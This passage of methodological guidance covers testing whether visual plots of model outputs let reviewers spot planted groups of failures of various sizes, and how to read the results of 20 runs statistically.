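
A plot can add almost nothing for a group of 200 failures, because reading outputs at random already finds it. The groups of 5, 10 and 50 are the most informative about whether a plot helps.

When a reviewer misses a group in a plot, the team can use the checks above to find out whether the group was lost in the embedding, the graph or the layout. If it is intact in all three, the cause is the drawing or the reviewer's attention.

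Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of how often a plot recovers the group. If it does so in 10 of 20 runs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 27% and 73%. Even if it misses the group in all 20, the true rate could be as high as 14%. The team should use any additional runs on the group sizes where the results are mixed.

The results apply only to this kind of failure among these ordinary outputs, so the team should repeat the test with several unrelated kinds of failure. It can then judge how well a plot with no visible failures rules out groups of different sizes. For example, if reviewers find planted groups of 50 in 19 of 20 plots but groups of ten in only 4, such a plot is good evidence against a similar group of 50 but very weak evidence against a group of ten.
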